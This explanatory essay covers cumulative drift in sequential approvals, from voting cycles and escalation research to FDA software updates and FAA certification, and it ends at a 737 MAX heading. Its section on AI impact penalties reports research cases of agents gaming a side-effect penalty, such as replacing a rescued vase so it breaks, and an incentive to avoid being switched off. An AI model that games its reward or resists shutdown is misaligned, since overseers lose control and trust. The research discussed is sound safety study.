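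The sum of the weekly changes is hard to argue with if money and lifelong pain can be measured on a single scale. The main dispute is whether people's values work that way. The answer matters less for someone approving changes, because even if one step is the first bad one, it looks almost exactly like the steps around it, and a reviewer who examines it alone is unlikely to pick it out.

#### Would a plan help?

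Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance, say 300, and keep to it. When he reaches 300, the money and the pain still favour moving on, but he also has his earlier decision to consider. The philosopher Michael Bratman added that someone who abandons such a plan has little reason to expect to keep to a later one, and so can expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

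Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this solution. If a woman plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26, she has more money and can't feel any extra pain, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. White raises a different objection in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015). A man who never makes a plan and ends up at 1,000 has clearly gone wrong, but he hasn't broken any plan. Making a plan is therefore good practical advice, but it doesn't explain the mistake.

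Tenenbaum and Raffman compare avoiding a life of pain to writing a book. No single minute of typing is necessary to finish a book, but an author who never types won't finish. In the same way, a thousand turns of the dial ruin the man's life even though no single turn does. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. White instead judges the man by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This is close to judging a change against an original baseline.

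Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not shown the self-torturer puzzle to be more than a version of the sorites, the paradox in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. If Elson is right, the self-torturer is a poor reason to revise decision theory. But it is still unsafe to infer that a series is acceptable because each step seems to be.

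Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets every earlier step, believes that an accidental injury caused his pain and expects no more offers. He seems reasonable each time he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony. A project manager who looks only at the current request is in much the same position, but could look up the earlier requests.

### Majority votes

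The self-torturer's preferences run in a circle, which some philosophers consider irrational in itself. A group's preferences can also run in a circle, even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose three councillors are considering four plans for the library and have already adopted plan a.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Councillor 1** | b | a | d | c |
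| **Councillor 2** | c | b | a | d |
| **Councillor 3** | a | d | c | b |

A council of three votes on one change to its plan at a time. Councillors 1 and 2 vote to replace plan a with plan b, councillors 2 and 3 vote to replace b with c, and councillors 1 and 3 vote to replace c with d. Each change passes two to one, and everyone votes honestly. Yet all three councillors prefer a to d, so the council ends up with a plan that every member thinks is worse than the one it started with.

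Nobody changed their mind. The council went wrong because a different pair formed the majority each time. Majority preference is another relation that doesn't carry over from single steps to the whole series, since majorities can prefer each option to the one before it without a majority preferring the last option to the first.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this can happen on a much larger scale. His theorem covers decisions with two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on a building and how much on books. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. If every plan would lose to some other plan in a majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities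 in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the series can end at a plan that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

The condition that every plan can lose is easy to meet. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that with an odd number of voters, an unbeatable plan normally exists only if the other voters pair off on exactly opposite sides of one voter's ideal, which is very unlikely. Tovey proved that with an even number of voters and two dimensions, the chance that every plan can lose quickly approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows.

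The theorem doesn't apply to decisions with only one dimension. Suppose councillors disagree only about how much to spend, and each likes a budget less the further it is from a favourite figure. Then if a majority prefers budget A to B and a majority prefers B to C, a majority also prefers A to C. So honest votes can't lead the council to a budget that every member likes less than the original.

#### Why real committees are more stable

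Miller observes that actual voting looks quite predictable and stable, even though McKelvey's theorem seems to predict that committees' decisions will wander widely. Part of the reason is that the theorem shows only that a path of votes exists. Someone who wanted to lead a committee along it would have to know every member's preferences, choose the proposals and their order, and rely on members to vote honestly each time without looking ahead.

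*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows how much depends on these assumptions. Members who know the whole agenda in advance can vote strategically. In the library example, councillor 2 likes c best but would vote against it after realizing that c would go on to lose to d. The council would then stop at b. British and American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the existing policy into the final vote, so the council would have to compare d directly with a and would unanimously reject d.

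Moving a policy further can also take more votes. Feld and colleagues use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. One vote can increase a policy's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If that radius were 250,000 dollars, the council would need at least twenty votes to move its plan 10 million dollars further out. The plan would probably also jump wildly from one side to the other along the way, which members would be likely to notice.

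Feld and colleagues found that limiting the size of each change makes this kind of drift away from the centre especially difficult. With two dimensions, according to Miller, a path that moved continuously instead of jumping could hardly ever reach a plan that everyone likes less than some alternative. Requiring large steps can also help. Feld and Grofman showed that if members refuse to consider proposals too similar to the existing policy, and the required difference is big enough, the group settles on a central set of policies.

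McKelvey's theorem is therefore weak evidence that committees often drift, but much better evidence that a majority at every step doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. The procedural protection can also fail if a council adopts option b one year and considers option c the next, because b is then the existing policy and nobody has to put option a back on the ballot.

### Changes that interact

Two changes can each be safe alone and dangerous together. Imagine a tank with an alarm that tells operators to shut it down when the pressure surges and a backup valve that releases the gas if they don't. Suppose that each safeguard fails in 1 surge out of 100, independently of the other, and that the company accepts a rupture in up to 2 percent of surges. These are the chances that a surge ruptures the tank:

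| | Alarm in place | Alarm removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve in place** | 0.01 percent | 1 percent |
| **Valve removed** | 1 percent | 100 percent |

One team asks to remove the valve because it is expensive to maintain. The reviewer sees that the alarm keeps the risk at 1 percent and approves. Another team asks to remove the alarm because it often goes off for no reason. Its reviewer works from a drawing that still shows the valve, also calculates 1 percent, and approves. Each calculation is correct for the plant the reviewer had in mind, but with both removed, every surge will rupture the tank.

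Adding up the separate effects would not have revealed the danger. Each removal alone raises the risk by 0.99 percentage points, so adding both increases to the original 0.01 percent would give a predicted risk of 1.99 percent, just under the company's limit.

The approval to remove the alarm did not carry over to the changed plant, because removing it was safe only while the plant had a working valve. A second reviewer who knew the valve was gone would have refused the request, so an accurate picture of the current plant would have been enough to prevent the accident. Such knowledge does not solve the self-torturer's problem, since he always knows where the dial is.

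It can be hard to keep that picture accurate because teams may review their changes at the same time, and a safeguard may be in place but unreliable, as the shuttle's backup O-rings were.

### Why more careful step tests are not enough

A careful step test is still useful for catching changes that are bad in themselves. But examining each change more closely would not have solved the approvers' problem in these cases. The self-torturer could measure the next increase in current perfectly and still not know whether a thousand such increases would be too many. The councillors' votes already correctly reflected the majority's preference for each new plan. Inspecting the alarm would not have shown that the valve was missing.

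A stricter limit on each step doesn't solve the problem either. If the library's manager had capped each rise at 2 percent, and the contractor had requested the full 2 percent every time, the cost would still have passed 26.5 million dollars, at the fiftieth request instead of the twentieth. The self-torturer could reach the same pain through 2,000 steps half the size.

A direct comparison with the starting point would reveal the problem in the self-torturer and council cases. In the tank case, it would do so only if someone assessed the plant with both safeguards gone, instead of comparing each removal separately with the original design.

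### How slippery-slope arguments differ

A slippery-slope argument is a prediction about what a first step will cause, though people often describe these cases as slippery slopes. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which someone might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. One of its examples is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might make confiscation cheaper, because the government would know which houses had guns. It might also discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer owners to vote against confiscation.

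Evidence about costs or voters can support or weaken such a prediction. But acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable whole even if no step leads to another. The library's twenty rises, for instance, could come from unrelated problems, none of which made the next more likely. A slippery slope, by contrast, may have only two steps, and the second can be large, sudden and openly debated.

The two problems also call for different advice. Someone who fears a slippery slope has a reason to refuse the first step even if it is harmless in itself, but the self-torturer should probably take the first few payments, as White argues, because they make him a lot of money before the pain gets too bad.

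That advice assumes that he will be able to stop. Portmore contrasts two views of what he should do if he can't be trusted to. Under possibilism, he should judge the first step by the best he could do afterwards, so he should take it. Under actualism, he should judge it by what he would in fact do, so he should never start if he would go all the way to 1,000. Portmore rejects both views. An approver who expects later reviewers to approve everything faces a similar choice.

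One of the mechanisms Volokh lists is close to cumulative drift. People may reasonably ignore gun registration because it is a small change, then ignore several other small changes, until together they come close to confiscation. Logic can't establish how often approvers behave this way, because that depends on their psychology.

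## Why people who approve in sequence keep approving

Someone who has approved nine requests may approve a tenth that they would have refused at the start. Psychologists have studied three biases that could explain this. People may want to be consistent with what they agreed to before, they may defend an earlier decision that went badly by putting more into it, or the earlier requests may have changed their sense of what is normal. The tenth approval may also not be due to bias, since a reviewer whose first nine approvals turned out well has some reason to trust the tenth request.

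These explanations differ most clearly in how they expect a reviewer to react to bad news.

| Explanation | The tenth request passes more easily if | Bad news about an earlier change makes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | The reviewer agreed to similar requests before | About as likely as before |
| **Defence of a past decision** | The reviewer approved a change that is now failing | More likely |
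| **Shifted norm** | It looks much like the ninth | About as likely, unless it reminds the reviewer of the original standard |
| **Rational updating** | Earlier changes turned out well | Less likely |

### Consistency with earlier agreement

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on consistency in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing every product in it. About 53 percent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 33 percent of those who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, and 22 percent of those who received only the second call.

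In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17 percent agreed if this was the first request, but 76 percent did if they had accepted a tiny safe-driving sign two weeks earlier. Even signing a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to 47 percent. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who complied came to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

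Later researchers called this the foot-in-the-door technique and mostly found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, put the correlation between receiving a small first request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that means about 58 percent agree with the first request and 42 percent without it. By the same calculation, Freedman and Fraser's strongest results correspond to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.6. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes direct replications in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but had no significant effect in Poland that year or in either country in 2013.

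The technique may matter even less for professional reviewers. In the 1984 meta-analysis, it worked only for prosocial requests, which serve some good cause, and a contractor's request for more money rarely qualifies. Dolinski (2009) points out that people grant and refuse several requests every day, so it is hard to see why one more should change their self-image. A project manager who has signed and rejected change orders for twenty years has even less reason to draw conclusions about their character from the latest one.

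A related technique, the low-ball, is closer to what happened with the library. Someone gets agreement to a request and then makes it slightly more demanding. Burger and Caputo (2015) found in a meta-analysis that this reliably produces more agreement than making the more demanding request at the start. It seems to work best when people have agreed in public and the increase is small. Both conditions hold when a council votes for a library in open session and is then asked for 5 percent more money. But the procedure involves only one increase, so it is better evidence about why a council approves the first increase than about why it approves the tenth.

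### Defence of a decision that went badly

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 University of Illinois students to play the role of a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive 10 million dollars, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions. Students gave the most to the previously chosen division when they had chosen it themselves and it was declining. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment, and Staw attributed it to self-justification, since cutting off the money would have meant admitting a mistake.

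The result has not held up well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a replication with 365 people that found no escalation, because participants simply invested more in the more promising division. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed Staw's procedure closely with 400 people online. These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that their participants gave to the division chosen earlier:

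| | Chosen by the participant | Chosen by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Division recovered** | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| **Division declined** | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, as Staw had found. But they did so whether it was succeeding or failing, and they gave less to failing divisions, which is the opposite of Staw's result. On average, those who had picked a failing division gave it 42 percent of the new money and its rival the rest. This looks like ordinary learning combined with some attachment to one's own choice.

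The attachment may come from preference rather than responsibility. People who choose a division usually like it better than the alternative, and they may go on liking it for the same reasons. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, separated the effects of preference and responsibility in two experiments. Once they accounted for how strongly people preferred the original course, responsibility had no further effect. Participants who agreed with the first decision but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had.

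The wider literature is more favourable to Staw. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of decades of research, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) found that people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, when they had already spent money or time, and when their ego was threatened. But a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if journals preferred to publish positive results, and the newer replications are a reason to suspect that here. Dhanda and colleagues also failed to replicate a well-known finding that responsibility and the prospect of regret make people persist with a bet.

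#### What happens after several renewals

Most of these experiments end after one decision to continue. In *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018) asked 110 students to fund a fictional radar-evading aircraft project that kept going wrong. After the initial investment, each student decided up to four times whether to abandon the project or provide more money.

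About 98 percent continued at the first of these decisions, and 68 percent never stopped. But they became less generous, and by the end they gave little more than the minimum allowed. They also became angrier and less confident. The average payments added up to about $17.2 million, for a project that had started with $6.3 million. The rules required anyone who continued to the end to spend at least $15 million, so even a reluctant participant could more than double the original commitment.

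Every student received bad news, so the experiment shows that people can persist despite it, but not that it made them persist. Jackson and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people making ten financial decisions tended to escalate right after the first failure and then pull back. If that is typical, the urge to defend a past decision should be strongest early in a series and would not explain a tenth approval well.

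### A shifted sense of what is normal

If each request resembles the previous one, a reviewer may stop noticing how far the requests have moved from the first. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested this in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants had to approve or reject other people's estimates of how much money was in jars of pennies. For some participants, the estimates became inflated gradually over many rounds, while for others they jumped to the inflated level. Gino and Bazerman reported that participants were more likely to approve the inflated estimates when the change had been gradual, partly because they hadn't noticed it.

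This experiment most closely resembles cumulative drift, but there are serious doubts about Gino's research. A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, all now retracted, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. The investigation is not evidence that the data in the 2009 paper are false, but the paper should count for little unless independent researchers reproduce its result with new data.

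David Levari and colleagues studied a related shift in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018). They showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6 percent, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to be consistent. In another version, people judged whether research proposals were ethical, and they rejected more of the borderline ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

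These findings support the idea that standards move with experience, but the direction depends on what the reviewer has been seeing. The explanation is that people judge a case partly by comparing it with other recent cases. A reviewer who sees fewer and fewer bad requests should therefore become stricter, which is the opposite of drift, and might eventually object to things that nobody used to mind. If bad requests became more common, the same comparison would make each of them look more ordinary, as damaged O-rings came to look at NASA.

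The dot experiments measured which dots people called blue, and reviewers can change how they describe a request without changing whether they would approve it. For example, a manager may stop calling a 5 percent rise "large" and still refuse it because the money has run out.

### When a good record is a reason to approve

Approving more readily after a run of good results can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer doesn't know how often a contractor's requests are bad, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n good requests and no bad ones, the probability that the next one is bad is 1/(n + 2). It starts at 50 percent and falls to about 9 percent after nine good requests. If the tenth is bad, the estimate for the eleventh rises to about 17 percent. The replications of Staw's experiment mostly fit this pattern, because people put more money where the results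 were good.

The calculation depends on outcomes, but a reviewer can easily count approvals instead. If the contractor has finished only three of the nine changes, the reviewer has three good results, and the chance that the next request is bad is still 20 percent. The other six approvals add no evidence because those changes aren't finished. As with the shuttle's safe flights, a good record is also weak evidence about a case that differs from the earlier ones.

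A contractor's perfect record is a good reason to believe that the next request is honest, but not that the total is acceptable. The library's first nine rises might all have paid for necessary work at a fair price. By then the cost would be about 15.5 million dollars, and the tenth rise would take it to 16.3 million. The council might not want a library at that price, even if every rise was justified.

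A reviewer who updates rationally on new evidence changes their forecast but keeps the same standard for approval. If they learn that a contractor is reliable, they should expect fewer defects, but they have no reason to tolerate more of them. A reviewer who wrote down at the start what would justify a refusal could later check whether they had changed their forecast or their standard.

### How closely the experiments resemble real approval

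Foot-in-the-door researchers usually study strangers asking householders for a favour. The householder gains nothing by agreeing and has no duty to anyone else. A project manager earns a salary for judging requests, works to written criteria and may need the contractor's cooperation for years. Needing that cooperation could make refusing more awkward than any wish to be consistent would.

Escalation experiments are closer to the subject, but they usually describe an uncomplicated project at a single moment (Meyer, 2012, *Early termination of failing projects*). *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* adds that most are hypothetical and that almost none have tested the effect of responsibility when the consequences were real. Jackson and colleagues thought their 68 percent might be too high because the students weren't risking their own money. But most managers aren't risking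 their own money either, and they also have reputations to protect, so the experiments could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

In two 2026 experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier mistake affects how long a manager persists with the next project. The effect depended on whether the manager had persisted too long with a failure or given up too early on a promising project. Students who play a manager for half an hour don't bring this history to the task.

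The dot experiments resemble jobs in which someone makes hundreds of quick judgments in a row, including approving an AI agent's actions one prompt at a time. They have little in common with a project board that meets once a month.

### Remedies and the mechanisms they address

#### Fresh reviewers

Someone who did not approve the first nine requests has no past approvals to defend or stay consistent with. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who took over someone else's failing project gave it 1.42 million dollars less than people who had chosen the project themselves. But people who took over a succeeding project also gave less, by 2.47 million dollars, so the newcomers were less attached to the project but no better at telling good projects from bad ones.

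A new reviewer can also keep approving. If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right about preferences, replacing a project's champion with a colleague who admires the project will achieve little. In the *Vicarious entrapment* experiments, new decision-makers who felt a personal connection to their predecessor tended to escalate on the predecessor's behalf. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested a change of responsibility again in 2022, with mixed results.

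A shifted norm is hard to remove by replacing people, because it can remain in the files. A newcomer who reads the last nine approvals to prepare will learn that 5 percent rises are normal. NASA replaced its responsible managers after Challenger, but their successors still came to accept foam loss. A new reviewer is therefore more useful if they see the original plan and the current total, and form an opinion, before reading how others justified each step.

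Having a different manager review each of the twenty requests would not have been enough to save the library. Managers applying the same rule would have approved the same requests, and none would have stayed long enough to see the cost rise.

#### Stopping rules set in advance

A stopping rule states at the outset what result would end the project or send it back to the people who first authorized it. The council might decide, for example, that construction will pause if the building has no roof by a certain date. People write such a rule before they have a failure to defend and before their standards have shifted. If they announce it, their wish to be consistent becomes a reason to stop. Jackson and colleagues list publicly stated limits among the pressures that can lead a decision-maker to abandon a failing project.

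The experimental support is thin. *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 paper by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, compared several ways to reduce commitment to a losing course, including minimum targets set in advance. It found that people escalated less if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021), Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues could not reproduce this accountability result in their first experiment, although they stayed as close to the original materials as possible. Their failure to do so doesn't change the case for minimum targets, which still rests mainly on the 1992 experiment and common sense.

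A stopping rule also works only if someone is willing to apply it. American presidents set conditions for further aid to South Vietnam and then ignored them. The person who wrote the rule may find reasons to reinterpret it once the project is in trouble, so it is safer for someone else to decide whether the rule requires the project to stop.

#### Separate approvers for continuation

An organization can have one person start a project and another decide whether it continues. Dunegan, a management researcher at Cleveland State University, tested this in a working organization because most of the earlier evidence came from students. The results supported the separation only under certain conditions. They did not support another common recommendation, making failure less risky for the people in charge. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend letting managers abandon a project without penalty,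 but their experiment did not test this.

The separation also weakens with each renewal. A continuation approver is independent at the first renewal, but by the second they have their own earlier decision to defend, and by the tenth they have seen as many small increases as anyone else on the project. Rotating the job would restore some independence but remove the person who best remembers how the project has changed. Each new approver would need a written account of the original plan and every departure from it.

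## Comparing a change with the current state or the original baseline

A new approver who has the original plan and a list of every departure from it still has to choose what to compare the next request with. Let s₀ be the state that people approved as a whole at the start, and sₙ the state after n changes. Let d(a, b) be the size of the difference between two states, and L the largest difference the approvers will accept. The two tests are:

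- Current-state baseline: approve change n if d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ≤ L.
- Original baseline: approve change n if d(s₀, sₙ) ≤ L.

If each change may differ from the current state by at most L, and differences simply add up, n changes can move the system as far as n × L from where it began. Measuring the same limit from the original baseline keeps the system within L of that baseline, however many changes are approved.

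The original-baseline test can allow a large single change. Suppose the council had allowed its library to cost anything within 6 percent of 10 million dollars. If the project's current cost were 9.4 million, one request could raise it to 10.6 million. Under the manager's step test, that increase of nearly 13 percent would have gone back to the council.

### Updates to medical software

People who test drugs call the problem bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, a series of passes can end with a drug much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration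 had just proposed letting companies update such software under a plan it approved in advance, without a separate review of each update.

Their model judges a program by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update from version f to version f′ is acceptable if no measure m falls by more than a margin ε and at least one improves:

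m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε for every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) for at least one.

The margin has a sensible purpose, because a program that finds many more tumours may be worth a few more false alarms. But the rule doesn't carry over from one update to the next. Let the margin be 0.05, and suppose that each update costs one measure 0.025 and gains the other 0.0125, with the two measures taking turns. A program that starts at 0.9 on both would change like this:

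| Updates approved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

Every update passes because one measure falls by only half the margin and the other improves. After twenty approvals, both measures are down 0.125, two and a half times the margin. A comparison with the original version would have stopped the second update, because that update leaves both measures lower than at the start, so neither has improved.

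#### How the approval policies performed

Feng and colleagues simulated several automatic policies. Reset compares each update with the version now in use, and Baseline compares it with the first approved version. Two error-controlled policies, BAC and BABR, require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also limit how often chance results in the patient data lead to a bad approval. BAC caps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. BABR gives a company more room for approvals when it produces versions that are better than the last "benchmark" version on every measure.

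In one simulation the proposed updates got slowly worse over 200 rounds, in the alternating pattern above. In another they improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds, for 100 rounds in all. These are the results for sensitivity, and those for specificity were almost the same:

| Policy | Slow decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Rise and fall: average |
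|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the first version** | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| **Reset** | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| **Baseline** | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.766 |
| **BAC** | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| **BABR** | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.787 |

Reset allowed bio-creep. It approved about nine of the declining updates, and sensitivity fell by 0.073. Baseline approved only one or two, and sensitivity fell very little.

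The order reversed when quality rose and fell. The first version was weak, so almost any update looked acceptable beside it. Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many that reversed earlier gains, and did hardly better than a policy of approving everything. Reset approved fewer than three updates and kept the improvements, because a version that is worse on both measures fails when compared with a good current version. An original baseline protects only the original level of quality, so it becomes a weak test once the system has improved.

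The error-controlled policies did well in both simulations because they keep track of every approved version. Their caution was a disadvantage when each proposal was a large improvement. In that case they averaged about 0.755 on both measures over the run, compared with 0.77 for Reset and 0.79 for approving everything. They also need fairly stable conditions. When the patient population kept changing so that an inferior version sometimes looked better, BAC averaged 0.687, which was worse than never updating at all (0.711).

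These simulations use invented updates, so we can't tell from them how often real companies would submit a declining series. They do show that neither simple baseline is safe in general, and that a company can cause bio-creep without bad intentions, for example by trying to make its software cheaper or easier to interpret.

### When the world moves on its own

The medical model holds the patient population constant in most of its tests. Outside a simulation, prices rise, people move and equipment wears out even if nobody approves a change. A comparison with the original baseline therefore mixes the effects of approved changes with the effects of everything else that has happened since.

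AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop software agents from causing side effects. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by earning a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here β sets how heavily side effects count. They compared three choices of baseline, each of which has an equivalent in the library project.

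| Baseline | What it compares the current state with | Library equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The world when the agent began | The 10 million dollars first approved |
| **Inaction** | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | What the original design would cost at today's prices |
| **Stepwise inaction** | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The cost just before the latest request |

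#### Interference and offsetting

The starting-state baseline can lead an agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one test, the agent walks to a goal while a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. If the sushi reaches the end of the belt, the customer eats it, which is an irreversible change. Under two of the three ways of measuring change, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it had been. An agent with no penalty for changing the world left the sushi alone most of the time.

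The inaction baseline solves this, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it can cause offsetting. In another test, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

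*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version to remove this incentive. The agent receives a penalty for an action's effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the effect later. In the paper's tests, the agent with a starting-state baseline blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and the agent with an inaction baseline put the vase back. The stepwise version avoided both mistakes, as it did in the tests in a revised version of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues.

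An approver who holds a project to its first plan can cause similar trouble. If a council insisted on the original 10 million dollars after wages rose sharply, the manager might have to cut rooms that everyone still wanted, which resembles interference. The council can avoid this by repricing the original design at current wages, so that the comparison excludes the wage increase.

#### Why the stepwise version allows accumulation

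The stepwise baseline moves after every action, so past effects become part of it. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each crate it drags across a room and loses 0.9 points because the crate scrapes the floor. It gains 0.1 points per crate and loses points for each scrape only once, so it will keep dragging crates however damaged the floor becomes. Under the inaction baseline, it would lose points for every old scrape again at each later step, so the penalties for even a few crates would soon exceed the reward. A cap on the summed penalties would also stop the agent. With a cap of 90 points, for example, it would have to stop after a hundred crates.

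The stepwise penalty can miss delayed effects. A contributor to the online discussion *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* gave the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact when the comparison is made, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the new baseline. Researchers can fix this by projecting the world forward with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterward, and comparing the two projections. This penalizes the action for the later break, but it still doesn't limit the total impact of many actions.

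*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes another problem with the stepwise baseline, using an example from Krakovna's later work. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may blow in and knock over a vase. People would want the agent to close the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door but gives it no further reason to close it. Organizations have the same problem with temporary changes. Once a bypass or waiver is part of the current state, a reviewer who compares each request with that state has no reason to ask for the bypass or waiver to be removed.

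Doing nothing can also be a misleadingly low standard. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent steering a car around a bend would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would mean a crash. Similarly, if a council must choose between another 5 percent and a library with no roof, almost any request will look good.

#### What followed

These tests date from 2018 and 2019 and used tiny grid worlds. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring whether an agent could still carry out other tasks later, which Krakovna also discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). To deal with offsetting, they suggested allowing all of it but continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task stayed done. Lindner and colleagues objected that some tasks have no clear end, that a large enough reward could outweigh new side effects, and that the agent would gain a reason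 to avoid being switched off. They concluded that researchers still needed a baseline that permits useful offsetting and prevents harmful offsetting.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggested a compromise in which the agent compares its plan with inaction over a limited period. It would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did years ago. Reversing old changes is riskier because people may have made decisions that depend on them, which is a good argument against treating the original state as something to restore. It is safer to use the original baseline to see how far things have moved, and let people decide what to do about the difference.

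### Aircraft that change a little at a time

Aviation regulators have tried for decades to use both comparisons. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when an aircraft design meets its safety standards. A manufacturer that later changes the design can apply to amend the certificate, which usually takes less work than getting a new one.

According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), before the early 1940s even fitting a different engine to an aircraft required a new certificate under the latest standards. This caused little trouble while the standards changed slowly. When they began to change faster, the cost of meeting them could discourage manufacturers from making any changes, including ones that improved safety. Regulators therefore began to require a new certificate only when a change was extensive.

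By 1997 a series of amendments could produce an aircraft very different from the one regulators had first approved. One jet airliner, which the FAA did not name, had become about 40 percent longer, and its maximum take-off weight had risen by 92 percent. The FAA had judged each change by itself and found none extensive enough to require a new certificate. Seven successive increases of 10 percent would produce a weight gain that large.

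#### The changed product rule

The FAA proposed that a changed aircraft should normally meet the standards in force on the date of the application. Under the proposal, older standards could still apply if the change was not significant, if part of the aircraft was unaffected by the change, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA would consider earlier changes when judging whether a change was significant, because several small ones could together be significant.

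The exceptions had a reasonable basis. The FAA argued that redesigning a part with a good service record could introduce new faults, and that replacing well-understood designs merely to comply with a newer rule made little sense. But the exceptions also allowed an aircraft to keep old parts under old standards through many rounds of changes.

The changed product rule, which the FAA adopted in 2000, requires regulators to judge a change's significance "in context with all previous relevant design changes" rather than looking at the latest change alone. But a significant change only brings newer standards to the changed and affected areas. The whole aircraft needs a new certificate only if a change is "substantial", and that test still depends on whether "the proposed change" is extensive enough. A manufacturer could therefore make several significant changes without ever making a substantial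 one.

#### The 737 MAX and the reviews after it

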